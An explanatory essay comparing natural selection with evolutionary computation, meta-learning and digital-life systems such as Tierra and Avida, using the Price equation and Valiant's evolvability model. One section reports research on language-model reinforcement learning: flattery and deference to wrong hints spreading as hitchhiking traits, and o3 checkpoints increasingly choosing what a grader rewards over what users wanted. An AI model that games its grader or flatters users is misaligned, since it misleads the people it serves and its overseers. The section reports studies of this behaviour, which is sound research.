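# Whether evolving programs and learned learning rules count as evolution, and what that implies for AI progress

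## What evolution requires, and which AI methods are compared with it

Natural selection is change in a population caused by heritable differences between its members that affect how many descendants they leave. Computer scientists have borrowed the idea from biology since the 1950s, and several AI methods now resemble it to some degree. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, varies them, scores them and builds the next generation from the better ones. In code evolution, the candidates are programs and a language model rewrites them. Meta-learning searches for a better learning rule, which is the procedure by which another system changes in response to experience. A few programs also rewrite the code that produces their own improvements.

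Whether any of this is evolution in the biologist's sense matters because people draw predictions from the comparison. The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest said in 2021 that evolutionary computation was "poised to provide the next generation of advances in AI", according to *Cyber-evolution* (ASU News). The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, but Boudry and Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine*. Such predictions depend on what evolution requires and what it reliably produces.

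### Three conditions for selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Members of a population differ (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more (heredity). Lewontin later reworded the heredity condition to require only that offspring resemble their parents in their traits more than they resemble unrelated individuals. This covers more cases, such as a population in which tall parents leave more children and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height doesn't affect anyone's success from then on.

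A small example shows why all three matter. Take 50 individuals of type A and 50 of type B. Each reproduces once, copies itself exactly and dies. An A leaves two offspring and a B leaves one. If p is the share of A now, and a and b are the offspring numbers of the two types, the share of A in the next generation is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Biologists call this rule the replicator dynamics. It takes A from 50% to 67%, then to 80%, then to 89%. Now remove one condition at a time:

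- Without variation, everyone is an A from the start, and the share stays at 100% however fast they breed.
- Without differential fitness, both types leave two offspring, and p′ equals p.
- Without heredity, a coin toss decides each newborn's type. The A parents still have twice as many offspring, but about half of all newborns are A in every generation.

The conditions require neither genes nor a struggle over scarce resources, though people associate both with Darwin. Lewontin pointed out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat, if one strain divides faster. Selection can also occur without cells. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a strand of RNA into a solution with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants multiplied faster and took over the mixture. With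 a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis in the solution, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the inhibitor was present.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, holds that variation need not be random and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. On that view, a process can still count as selection when a language model generates edits that it predicts will help, or when an engineer decides what counts as success. Godfrey-Smith adds that selection may explain less of the result when variation already tends toward useful changes.

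The three conditions do not guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents. The two effects can cancel, leaving average height unchanged. The Price equation, an exact accounting rule for change in a population, separates these effects. Counting offspring can also mislead. If every individual splits into two, but type A does so every day and type B every two days, all of them leave the same number of offspring. A still takes over, because its numbers double each day while B's grow by about 41% a day. The conditions are best treated as a fairly reliable guide to where selection is at work.

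### Paradigm and marginal cases

Many processes meet the three conditions only partly. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith proposed treating "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes the scheme as a multidimensional space in which each population has a position. Paradigm cases can evolve new and useful structures, while marginal cases show only some Darwinian features. Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses marginal because they multiply at different rates but have no source of mutation.

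Copying fidelity is one of the dimensions. If copying is too inaccurate, each generation loses what selection gained in the one before, which biologists call error catastrophe, and if copying is perfect, nothing new appears. Cells with a nucleus make at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs copied. Computers copy files with hardly any errors, so variation in software has to come mostly from sources other than accidental copying errors.

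Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, which maps each possible variant to its success. On a smooth landscape, a small change in a variant makes a small difference to its success, so a population can improve step by step. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that adaptation by small steps breaks down on a rugged landscape, where a small change can raise or lower success unpredictably. The landscape for programs is often rugged, since one wrong character can stop a program from running.

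How much a variant's success depends on its own features also matters. An animal's limb length is one such feature, but whether lightning strikes the animal is luck. When luck and circumstance decide which animals reproduce, the population changes by drift rather than selection. A song that spreads because its publisher can afford advertising is a similar case and, by extension, so is an AI model that gains users through its maker's sales network.

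Boudry and Friederich add the route of inheritance. In vertical inheritance, features pass from a few parents to their offspring, and lineages form a branching tree. In horizontal inheritance, features pass between contemporaries, as when bacteria exchange genes or a company adopts a competitor's idea. The more features pass horizontally, the more tangled the tree becomes, and the harder it is to say which lineage has succeeded.

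These dimensions are hard to measure. O'Connor imagines two landscapes, one moderately smooth throughout and the other half flat and half jagged. Both could have the same average smoothness, but selection would behave quite differently on them. Godfrey-Smith concedes that the space is a tool for thinking and that some of its quantities may only be gradable as high or low. Such rough grades are enough for comparing methods, as long as anyone who calls one process "more Darwinian" than another says in which respect.

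### A basic evolutionary algorithm

Most evolutionary algorithms follow the same outline, which Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, sets out in roughly these steps:

1. Decide how to represent a candidate solution, and write an objective function, a formula or test that gives each candidate a score.
2. Generate a starting population at random.
3. Score every candidate.
4. Select candidates to serve as parents, with better scores improving the chances.
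5. Apply variation operators to the parents. Mutation changes a candidate at random, and crossover combines parts of two candidates.
6. Return to step 3 with the new population, and stop when a score is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

For instance, a search for the highest point of a mathematical surface can use pairs of coordinates as candidates, the height at each point as the score, and small random shifts as mutations. To evolve a neural network, the search can use full lists of the network's connection strengths as candidates and score each one by how closely the network's outputs match the desired ones. The smallest population is one parent and one mutant, and the better of the two becomes the next parent.

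The return to step 3 matters because repeated selection changes which new variants are likely to arise. *Evolution and Natural Selection* uses this point to answer Hugo de Vries, the biologist who gave the word "mutation" its modern use and who called natural selection "only a sieve", able to discard variants but not create them. Suppose that a population lacks one mutation for a working eye, and that the mutation does its job only in individuals with a certain genetic background. While that background is rare, the mutation will almost never occur in an individual that has it. If the background is useful for some other reason and its carriers multiply, each carrier is another chance for the eye to appear. In the same way, an algorithm that makes ten copies of a half-working program gives the next round of edits ten chances to make it work.

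*Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) traces the idea of artificial evolution to the late 1940s, when John von Neumann began to design self-reproducing machines that could pass mutations on to their offspring. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed teaching a machine through mutations and a human judge's feedback. Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first substantial experiments at Princeton between 1953 and 1956, in which patterns in a grid of cells reproduced, exchanged material and parasitized one another. Most of the researchers who followed wanted a practical tool for optimization. Lawrence Fogel developed evolutionary programming and John Holland developed genetic algorithms in the United States, while Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in Germany. According to *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017), neither Fogel's method nor the first evolution strategy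 used a population or crossover, and Holland was the first to recognize the importance of both. John Koza's genetic programming, which breeds executable programs, followed around 1990. According to Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing*, the schools worked separately for about 15 years before researchers in the early 1990s began to treat them as variants of one technology.

### Inner and outer loops

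Meta-learning has a different structure. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. A learning rule specifies those adjustments, including their size. An engineer ordinarily picks this rule, but meta-learning adjusts the rule with two nested loops. The inner loop trains one learner under a given rule. The outer loop measures how well learners perform after such training and changes the rule.

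An outer loop can start with twenty versions of a learning rule that differ in the size of the adjustments they make. It trains a fresh network with each version, keeps the five rules whose networks did best, makes altered copies of those five and repeats the process. The rules are the population, and the networks serve only to test them. An outer loop can also work on a single rule by calculating which small change would improve the trained network and making that change, without any reproduction. Both procedures are called "meta-learning", so the label alone does not establish whether a method involves selection.

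Animals are a natural comparison because evolution shaped their brains over many generations, and each brain learns within one lifetime. *Evolution and Natural Selection* observes that selection built brains that can reason and plan, and so can improve ideas without trying out every variant in the real world. The two loops can therefore work by different means, since a process of variation and selection may produce a device that makes further improvements in some other way.

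### Two questions and five tests

A process can meet the definition of evolution and still not do what life's evolution did. Spiegelman's RNA met all three conditions, and the result was RNA that copied itself faster. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2015 that many digital worlds with variation, inheritance and differential reproduction showed an early burst of activity and then no further qualitative change. Scale may be part of the difference. Altenberg estimates that a single species of ocean bacterium produces some 3 × 10²⁷ mutations a day, far more than any computer could produce. The way bodies develop may also be part of it. Clegg (2008), in *An Introduction to Evolution for Computer Scientists*, found only a "token correspondence" between evolutionary computation and nature, partly because living things develop from gene to body through a long and complex process, while most algorithms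 go almost straight from code to result.

A process can also fail the definition of evolution and still bring fast progress, as aircraft design did under engineers who could calculate what a change would do. Five tests help to separate whether a process counts as evolution from how far it might go. Copying, inheritance and unequal numbers of descendants bear on the first question. The standard of success and the origin of new variants bear more on the second.

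1. Do variants get copied? A successful bacterium makes more bacteria. In trial-and-error learning, by contrast, a successful behavior does not make more behaviors; the brain registers the good result and produces similar behavior later. Evolutionary algorithms do copy their candidates, although the copying machinery lies outside the candidates themselves.

2. Do offspring inherit their parents' differences? A program that differs from its parent by one edited line clearly does. A program that a model writes from scratch, knowing only the score of the previous attempt, has a predecessor but hardly a parent.

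3. Does success change the number of descendants? A leaderboard that ranks programs without affecting which ones get copied involves no selection. Terminology can confuse matters here. In population genetics "fitness" means the expected number of offspring, while in evolutionary computation, Altenberg notes, it is shorthand for the score. A candidate with twice the score need not leave twice the offspring.

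4. Who or what defines success? With imposed fitness, a designer writes down the score. With emergent fitness, success consists only in persisting and being copied in an environment, as it does for wild organisms. Both can satisfy Lewontin's conditions.

5. Can the way variation is produced itself evolve? In a cell, the machinery that copies, repairs and recombines DNA is a product of that same DNA, so selection can alter it. A typical evolutionary algorithm keeps its variation operators in separate code that no candidate can touch. There are partial exceptions. In the evolution strategies that Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describe, each candidate carries its own mutation settings along with its solution, and settings that tend to produce good offspring spread with them.

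## What selection and machine learning share mathematically

Comparisons between evolution and learning usually start from resemblances. Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, compare birds that nest on the ground and lose their nests in a rare flood with a model that fits its training data so closely that it fails on new cases. Parallels like this can suggest research ideas, but they are hard to test. The equations behind selection and machine learning are easier to compare, and some of them are the same. Some of these shared equations hold for nearly any process of change, so less follows from them.

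### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits a change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. Suppose that variant i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has trait value zᵢ. Let wᵢ be its relative fitness, the number of offspring it leaves divided by the population average, so that w averages 1. The offspring of variant i then make up a share qᵢwᵢ of the next generation. If their trait differs from their parents' by Δzᵢ, the change in the mean is

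Σqᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ = (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ) + ΣqᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Because w averages 1, the first bracket on the right is the covariance of fitness and trait, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. With E for an average over the parents, the equation becomes

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Suppose three equally common variants have trait values 1, 2 and 3 and relative fitness 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The mean trait value is 2. After reproduction, the variants make up 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the population and the mean is 2.333, so the selection term is 1/3. If biased copying also makes every offspring's trait value 0.1 lower than its parent's, the second term, which biologists call transmission, is −0.1, and the mean rises by only 0.233.

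The transmission term weights each parent by its number of offspring. If only the third variant's offspring fall short of their parents, by 0.3, the term is −0.15, because that variant leaves half of all offspring. The unweighted average shortfall across parents is only 0.1.

The derivation needs only a set of shares before and after a change, with w as the ratio between them. It uses no facts about genes, bodies or reproduction, so it also applies to someone who holds three hypotheses with different degrees of confidence and updates them on new evidence. In that case, w is how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence, relative to the average. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) accordingly describes the Price equation as "an accounting correspondence", not a separate law of how fitness itself changes.

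For the same reason, the equation cannot forecast anything unless someone supplies the fitness values. If each variant in the example keeps breeding at its old rate and copies itself exactly, the selection term falls from 0.33 to about 0.24 in the next generation, partly because the population has become less varied. That figure depends on the assumed breeding rates, which have to come from knowledge of the organisms.

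### Force, metric, bias and noise

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to derive a formula that covers both natural selection and the standard methods for training neural networks. The first step is to draw the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. If f is the slope of that line, then Cov(w, z) = f × Var(z), where Var(z), the variance, measures how much the trait varies. In the example above, the slope is 0.5 and the variance is 2/3, so the covariance is again 1/3.

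With many traits, f becomes a list of slopes and the variance becomes M, a table of variances and covariances. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, calls f the force and M the metric, because M rescales the effect of the force in each direction. The transmission term becomes a bias b, and a term ξ for random noise completes the formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ can be the average traits of a population or the parameters of a single neural network. Frank connects the two cases by letting the population narrow around its average. The slope of the fitted line then approaches the gradient, which is the slope of performance at a single point.

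A model with one parameter shows how two training methods fit the formula. The parameter θ starts at 1, and performance is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. The slope at the starting point is 4. A gradient method with a fixed step size of 0.1 multiplies the slope by 0.1 and moves θ to 1.4. Newton's method divides the slope by the size of the curvature, 2, and moves θ to 3 in one step. The force in both methods is the slope, while the metric is 0.1 for the gradient method and 0.5 for Newton's method.

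Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. Adam, a popular refinement, also carries part of earlier steps into the next one (momentum) and gives each parameter its own step size. In Frank's scheme, the four processes compare roughly as follows.

| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
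| Natural selection | Slope of fitness against traits | Variances and covariances in the population | Differences between parents and offspring | Chance events |
| Newton's method | Gradient | Inverse of the curvature | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient | Fixed step size | None | Choice of examples |
| Adam | Gradient | Step size for each parameter, set from past gradients | Momentum | Choice of examples |

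Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and describes it as a notational partition of change. A poor algorithm fits it as well as a good one does. Even a program that changes its parameters at random, regardless of performance, fits the law, with a force of zero and all of the change in the noise term. So the fact that selection and Adam both fit does not show that they have the same powers.

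The processes differ in where they get their force and metric. Newton's method calculates both from derivatives at one point. A population gets its metric from the variation it already contains, so selection cannot move it in a direction in which its members do not differ. Engineers are limited instead by computation, since the full table of curvatures for a network with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. This is one reason to use a metric that is easier to compute, such as Adam's.

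### Gradients from random perturbations

Modern evolution strategies for neural networks use selection to estimate a gradient without calculating any derivatives. They make many slightly altered copies of a network, score each copy, and move the original toward the alterations that scored well.

To see why, let F be the score and let each copy have parameters θ + σε, where ε is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the alterations. If σ is small, performance near θ is close to a straight line:

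F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ(ε · ∇F)

where ∇F is the gradient. Multiply both sides by ε/σ and average over many random draws. The first term on the right vanishes, because ε averages zero. In the second, the random numbers are independent of each other and have variance 1, so the average of ε(ε · ∇F) is ∇F itself. With n copies, the estimate is

∇F ≈ (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

In the earlier example, with θ = 1 and σ = 0.1, a copy with ε = +1 scores −3.61 and a copy with ε = −1 scores −4.41. Multiplying each score by its ε and adding the results gives 0.8. Dividing that by 2 × 0.1 gives 4, the true slope.

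Strictly, the formula estimates the slope of the average score across the cloud of copies. This is useful when the score changes in jumps, like the number of tests a program passes. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves such a score the same, so its ordinary slope is zero almost everywhere, but the average across the cloud still changes smoothly. For the same reason, the method can estimate a meta-gradient when a learner's training is too long or too irregular to differentiate.

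The Price equation gives the same result. Suppose all scores are positive and each copy leaves offspring in proportion to its score. The selection term for the population's average parameters then equals σ² times the gradient of the cloud's average score, divided by that average score. One round of breeding would therefore move the average parameters in the same direction as one gradient step. But the algorithm discards every copy after scoring and draws the next set around the new center, so even a high-scoring copy leaves no descendants of its own.

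Noise is the main drawback. If performance is nearly linear around θ and the algorithm subtracts the original network's score from every copy's score, the expected squared error of the estimate is about d/n times the squared length of the true gradient, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of copies. A billion-parameter network would therefore need about a billion copies for the signal to match the noise. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients, works backward from the network's error and finds all billion slopes with a few times the computation needed to run the network once.

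Many researchers therefore believed that evolution strategies could not scale to modern language models. But in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used these strategies to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, adjusting every parameter without first reducing the search to fewer directions. They describe this as the first success of its kind and as an alternative to reinforcement learning, the dominant method for this stage of training.

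A likely explanation is that the problem is easier than the number of parameters suggests. If most random changes to a pretrained model barely affect its score, the estimate only has to be good in the few directions that matter. That would make the result specific to fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues started from models that gradient descent had already trained on huge amounts of text, so their success is weak evidence that random perturbations could have built those models from scratch.

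### What a learner cannot find from scores alone

None of this shows what selection can achieve in a reasonable time. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a way to answer that question in his 2009 paper *Evolvability*. He treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning in which the learner finds out how well it does overall but never sees the right answer in any particular case.

In the model, an organism meets conditions and responds to each with +1 or −1. For example, it might make a protein or not, depending on which of n chemicals are present. An ideal function f gives the best response to every condition x, and the organism's current function r gives its actual response. Performance is the average of f(x)r(x) over the conditions that occur. It is 1 if the organism is always right, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it is always wrong.

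In each generation, the process produces a limited number of mutants of r and estimates their performance on a limited sample of conditions. If some mutants beat r by a set margin, one of them, chosen at random, becomes the next r. Otherwise, the next r comes from those that perform about as well as before. A class of functions counts as evolvable if this process gets close to perfect performance for every ideal function in the class, with the number of mutants, the sample size and the number of generations growing no faster than some fixed power of n. This limit rules out any requirement that doubles with each added chemical.

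Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond only if chemicals 2, 5 and 9 are all present" are evolvable when every combination of chemicals is equally likely, but parity functions are not. In a parity function, the right response depends on whether the number of chemicals present from some hidden subset is odd or even.

A nearly correct subset scores no better than a random wrong one. Suppose an organism has the right subset except for one extra chemical. Its response is right whenever that chemical is absent and wrong whenever it is present, so its performance is 0. Every other wrong subset also scores 0, so selection cannot favor one wrong subset over another. With 100 chemicals, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets. Other kinds of functions do not help much either, because no function can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with over 10,000 of the parities.

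With labelled examples the problem becomes easy. If only chemicals 1 and 3 are present and the right response is the one for "odd", then exactly one of the two belongs to the hidden subset. Each example is an equation of this sort, and slightly more than 100 random examples usually determine the subset. A computer can then solve the equations by the elimination method taught in school algebra. (A few wrong labels would ruin the calculation, so the method is also brittle.)

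In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that Valiant's evolving organisms can learn the same classes of functions as a learner that works only from correlations. Such a learner may propose any function g and receive an approximate average of f(x)g(x), which is the correlation between its proposal and the ideal function f. It can easily simulate an organism, because measuring a mutant's performance amounts to asking for a correlation. Conversely, Feldman showed how to design mutations so that selection among them carries out the steps of any algorithm that relies on correlations alone. With suitable mutations, selection on scores can thus do much more than blind trial and error.

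A second limit follows from the equivalence. Some learning algorithms use averages that involve the conditions alone, such as how often chemicals 1 and 2 occur together, but an organism's score does not reveal these. This makes no difference when the frequency of every condition is fixed in advance, because the mutations can be designed for those frequencies. When the same mutations must work for any frequencies, Feldman proved that some simple classes are not evolvable, although algorithms with access to the extra averages can learn them. One such class is threshold rules, which add up weighted inputs and respond if the total passes a threshold. Feldman later showed that threshold rules become evolvable under a more finely graded score, as long as no condition falls too close to the threshold.

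A gradient from labelled examples carries more information than a score because it depends on the particular input and the right answer, and because it gives a separate slope for every parameter instead of one number for the whole network. However, a gradient averaged over a very large batch is a collection of aggregate statistics, and gradient descent also does badly on large parity problems. The elimination method works on these problems because it uses each example exactly.

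These limits apply to a learner that receives only scores. Valiant's model doesn't cover a system that can also see which test failed and what the right output was. The theorems also concern whole classes of functions, so they don't prevent a lineage from finding one particular parity function if its mutations happen to favor it.

### Why traits spread during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models, and its mathematics is close to that of selection. The model produces several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The possible answers resemble a population in which each answer's probability is its share. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* notes that some simple forms of this training follow the replicator dynamics, with the value of each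 action in place of fitness. But as in other trial-and-error learning, the answers leave no offspring, and training changes the network that produces them.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for LLM post-training. Here z is the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery, and w is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A flattering answer remains flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term is zero for such traits. The trait becomes more common exactly when Cov(w, z) is positive, whether or not the reward depends on the trait. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it with the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness alone from 1959, which developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

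In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from another person. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Across training runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The questions had four options, so a hint that was right 25% of the time was no better than a guess. When tested with wrong hints, models that had trained with hints right at least half the time followed almost every one, while those that had trained with worse hints, or none, ignored them. The models learned to defer to hints when doing so helped them earn reward, and they kept deferring when it no longer helped.

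A second experiment followed 15 internal features of another small model during training on arithmetic word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker, mostly within the first five of 20 steps. The changes calculated with the Price equation for each step had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

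That number is a weaker test of the theory than it looks, because the equation had to hold in this setup. To calculate w, Soubki and colleagues needed the model from both before and after each training step. They had also frozen the layers in which they measured the features, which fixed the transmission term at zero. Any mismatch therefore comes from sampling or measurement. The experiment does show that a modest sample of answers is enough to track a trait through training, which would be useful for auditing. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and say that forecasts would need further assumptions about how the model changes.

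Forecasting requires a theory of what makes w high or low. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) attempts to provide one. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Reasoning about what the grader will reward can help on nearly any task, so varied training reinforces it more often than a trick that works on only one kind of puzzle.

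The framework is close to selection in what it measures. How often a trait appears is an average over answers, so the Price equation holds for every change in it. The pressures behind the change are another matter, since they depend on how neural networks learn. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows both sides. Its author likens it to replicator dynamics "with a few additional moving pieces". The replicator rule from the previous section can be rearranged to give the change in the share p of type A in one generation:

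p′ − p = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

As a rough translation, let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its reward, and let a and b be the success rates with and without such reasoning. Then p grows if a is larger than b, but slowly while p is close to zero.

With learning added, both success rates improve with practice, and each improves faster the more often the model uses that approach. Reward-seeking can therefore become dominant from an equal start if the model gets better at it more quickly. Training on one task also changes behavior on similar tasks, so every task reinforces a habit that helps on all of them. In simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be before it took over, and the relationship was nearly linear on a logarithmic plot. The author considers several of the assumptions unrealistic, including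 that skill gained without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about it.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and found no effect. Both tests compared earlier and later stages of a model's training, so neither shows what effect more varied training tasks would have had.

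## Who defines success: scores set by designers and survival in digital worlds

The Price equation works with fitness values from any source. In an evolutionary algorithm, they come from a score the designer sets. Among bacteria, fitness is emergent, and a strain's fitness can change when other strains arrive.

Artificial life researchers, who try to build lifelike systems in computers and other media, have looked for ways to give software this kind of emergent fitness. The biologist Thomas Ray built one of the best-known such systems, Tierra. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, complained that the candidates in most simulations of evolution are inert data, which the simulator copies if they pass its test. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what selection will favor, and the candidates are not free to "invent their own fitness functions". Ray instead let the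 programs in Tierra copy themselves.

### Competition and parasites in Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. (Ray avoided running the programs directly on a real machine, where evolving code might have turned into viruses that were hard to eradicate.) A run begins with a single handwritten program of 80 instructions, which copies itself in four steps:

1. It searches for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
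2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It runs a copying procedure, which moves its instructions into the block one at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which turns the copy into a separate program with its own simulated processor.

The parent then starts on another copy. Each one takes a little over 800 executed instructions.

Programs compete for processor time and memory. A routine called the slicer gives each program a short turn to run. When memory is about 80% full, which takes some 375 programs of the original length, a second routine, the reaper, starts deleting programs. It generally removes the oldest first, but programs that make errors move up the queue. From then on, a program that copies itself in fewer steps tends to leave more descendants before it is deleted. Variation comes from random bit flips, including one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions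 copied.

In ordinary machine code nearly every such flip would produce a broken program, so Ray designed a more forgiving language. It has 32 instructions, each stored in five bits, so flipping any bit yields another valid instruction. Programs also jump by searching for a nearby pattern in the code, as the original does to find its own ends, instead of using an exact numerical address. Both choices make the fitness landscape smoother.

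Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. One kind starts with a single flipped bit in the pattern that marks the copying procedure. The altered pattern matches the one that marks the end of the program, so the mutant calculates its length as 45 and produces offspring of 45 instructions, without a copying procedure. These offspring can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program searches for a copying procedure, it finds one in a neighbor and runs that. It reproduces faster than the neighbor because it has only 45 instructions to copy instead of 80.

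Ray had awarded no points for parasitism, and a score for copying oneself in isolation would have given the parasite zero, because it could not reproduce without its neighbors. Once parasites were common, resistance became useful, and some programs of 79 instructions were immune. Later parasites got around the immunity. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor then produced copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left communities of close relatives. Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved in these communities, and cheaters then invaded the groups.

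The designer still has much influence in such a world. The slicer, for example, can give every program equal time, which favors short programs, or give longer programs more, which favors long ones if the extra time is large enough. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that evolution improved the programs' algorithm by a factor of 5.75 within a few hours. It also produced a technique that human programmers call unrolling the loop, which means copying several instructions on each pass to reduce bookkeeping. Ray had not set speed as a goal, but he had written an environment that favored faster programs.

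### Rewards and reproduction in Avida

Avida, a later system, also uses self-copying programs, but the experimenter can reward them for performing tasks. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how small random changes can produce an organ that needs many parts to work, a question that had troubled Darwin.

They chose a logic function called EQU in place of an organ. It compares two 32-bit strings and returns 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. The only logical operation in Avida's language is NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs.

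Each population started as 3,600 copies of a handwritten program that could reproduce but perform no logic. The programs lived on a grid, where each newborn replaced either a neighbor or its parent. A program received extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions. The two simplest functions doubled its processor time, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Because these rewards multiplied together, a program that performed all nine would run about 34 million times as fast as an equally long program that performed none.

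When Lenski and colleagues rewarded every function, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. They then ran ten populations in each of 36 environments that left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, and EQU evolved in 124 of those 360, or 34%. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though those populations tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. This resembles the problem with parity functions in Valiant's model, where a nearly correct organism scores no better than one that is far from correct.

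No single one of the eight simpler functions was necessary, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 programs whose offspring first performed EQU. In a population that Lenski and colleagues followed in detail, the lineage reached EQU after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the successful offspring, EQU disappeared. An algorithm that kept only the best candidate in each round would have discarded this lineage.

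Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions, and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. That is a good answer for biology, but it is less reassuring for an engineer, because someone has to supply the intermediate rewards, and for an entirely unfamiliar problem nobody may know which ones lead to a solution.

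Avida thus mixes the two kinds of fitness. A program's expected rate of reproduction is the product of its copying efficiency, which is emergent, and its rewards, which the experimenter imposes. The rewards were decisive for EQU. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved it, the mutation that produced it damaged other abilities and would have been harmful without the reward. A standard evolutionary algorithm would use the rewards to choose parents, but in Avida they give a program more processor time, and the program still has to copy itself.

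### Replicators without a handwritten ancestor

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that can already reproduce. Natural selection cannot explain the first such program, because selection acts only on things that reproduce. Ray deliberately skipped the stage where replicators first form, but others have tried to let them form by themselves. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces this work from Barricelli's experiments to a recent series of experiments at Google.

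The Google experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, or epoch, the simulation joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one 128-byte program and split it again. The combined program could overwrite any part of itself as it ran. The simulation had no score and never created or deleted programs, so a replicator could spread only by writing itself over others.

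Little happened at first in a typical run, but in 40% of 1,000 runs, copies of a replicator took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected take-overs by compressing the soup, because a file full of copies shrinks much more than random bytes do. Take-overs still occurred in about half of the runs when the researchers switched off random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings. Only 3 in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs ended in a take-over. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other, and less because of lucky starting strings or random mutations.

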